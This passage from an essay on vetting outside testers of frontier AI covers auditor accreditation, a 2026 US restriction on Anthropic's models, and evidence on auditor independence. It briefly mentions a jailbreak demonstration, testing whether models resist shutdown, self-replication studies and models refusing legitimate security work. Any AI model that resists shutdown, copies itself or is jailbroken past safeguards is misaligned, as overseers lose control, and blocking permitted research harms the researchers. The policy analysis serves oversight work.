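The paper proposes accreditation for auditors as well. A basic level would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in specialties such as cybersecurity or alignment. People without accreditation could still join an audit in a limited role, for example as technical analysts. The paper also proposes training graduate students and other academics, on the grounds that the field is otherwise unlikely to find enough auditors without a stake in the result.

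A separate nonprofit would oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Governments would approve the standards, and several governments could appoint board members so that no single one controls the nonprofit. The board would also need many members from outside the AI and auditing industries.

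Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects that a closed network would take over this role. It points out that investors in AI companies also fund organizations that assess those companies, and warns that the people defining the danger could become "its official referees". The group is a partisan critic of content moderation, and much of its article relies on who has worked with whom. The concern about funding is still fair, and Brundage and colleagues share it. They want varied funding and public rules on conflicts of interest.

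An independent body might admit critics whom a company would reject, but it could also set standards that only established groups can meet. It would take years to build, and if it decided slowly, a model might no longer be at the frontier by the time testers got an answer. Misuse would probably be about as rare as under company vetting, provided the body promptly learned what companies see in their logs.

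### The restriction of June 2026

The US government has already decided who may use a frontier model, though without an independent body or published criteria. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to approved organizations. Three days later, the government ordered the company to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*).

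Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Most public information about the reason for the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem sound small.

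Fifty-four security professionals asked the government on June 14 to lift the order and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" in future, according to Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Mythos 5 had returned earlier, but only for approved American organizations. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

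Anthropic's October criteria for newer Mythos models have no nationality requirement. But for almost three weeks in June, outside testers with ordinary accounts couldn't study Fable 5. Nationality was also a poor measure of good faith. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep an account while excluding British staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

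### Researchers who moved to open-weight models

In July 2026, TechCrunch reported that the companies' restrictions were hindering legitimate security research. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* excerpts the story, and Begeek gives a fuller account. Thompson complained that answers were inconsistent and limits changed almost daily, even inside the vetted programs, and said this pushed serious researchers toward downloadable models such as GLM. An unnamed researcher at a smartphone parts maker said that, outside Anthropic's program, the tools became almost useless once they detected security work.

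These are a few people's experiences, and not everyone switched because of filters. Paolo Stagno is chief technology officer of CrowdFense, a company that buys and sells unknown software flaws. He finds the vetted programs infantilizing, but his team uses local models for its most sensitive work mainly to keep its discoveries from leaking, so looser filters wouldn't bring that work back. Lawyers and security staff at Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, also use open-weight models when data can't leave the building, and for authorized attacks that commercial models regularly refuse.

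Defenders who switch to open-weight models lose some capability, but a slightly weaker model may be good enough for analyzing malware. Testers of model behavior lose much more, because testing GLM can't show whether Claude resists shutdown. If they switch, they can still produce useful findings about capability, but only the developers and the people they admit will be able to study the propensities of the most widely used closed models.

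### What evidence would settle the disagreement?

#### How often would people abuse the protection?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many approved users it has removed for misuse, or how many rejected applicants later proved harmless. Those figures would be more useful than arguments about principle in deciding who counts as a good-faith tester.

A patient attacker can pass informal vetting, as a case from open-source software shows. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to XZ Utils, a compression tool on many Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, that person added a hidden way to break into computers that used the tool. Relying on a good track record did not prevent this, though an ID check might have helped.

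#### Do vetted groups stay critical?

Evaluators can criticize companies they depend on, as METR did in its report on OpenAI's agents. However, METR's investigators admitted that concern for future access had affected some of their judgment calls. OpenAI's two testing partners also identified their own accidents. These examples are encouraging, but they don't include anything a vetted group chose not to publish.

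Better evidence comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment there, published in 2013, in which randomly selected factories were assigned an auditor instead of choosing their own. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

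The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. An AI evaluation also involves more judgment than a pollution reading. The experiment still supports one point of the third position, that a qualified auditor may report differently when the company under review doesn't choose or pay them.

#### Do amateurs find what professionals miss?

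People who are not security researchers sometimes find serious flaws. In January 2019, a 14-year-old in Arizona discovered that Apple's FaceTime let callers listen in before the other person answered. His mother spent more than a week trying to get Apple's attention, and the company turned off group calls only after the flaw became public. Andres Freund, a database programmer at Microsoft, discovered the XZ Utils attack because he wondered why some logins took half a second longer than usual. He was an expert programmer but not a security researcher, and nobody had asked him to look.

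Such cases get attention because they are unusual, and they don't show what share of amateur reports is worthless. Google's experience with AI-written bug reports suggests that it can be very high. The main studies of self-replication also came from nonprofits, universities, companies and a government institute, not from hobbyists. Controlled experiments with hundreds of runs take money and time that most amateurs don't have.

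Amateurs may be more useful for noticing odd behavior that professionals can then test properly. AI models that search code for vulnerabilities offer a loose parallel. TechTarget reports that in tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the major models' findings overlapped little. If people differ in a similar way, a developer would learn more from a few dissimilar testers than from many who hold the same certificate.
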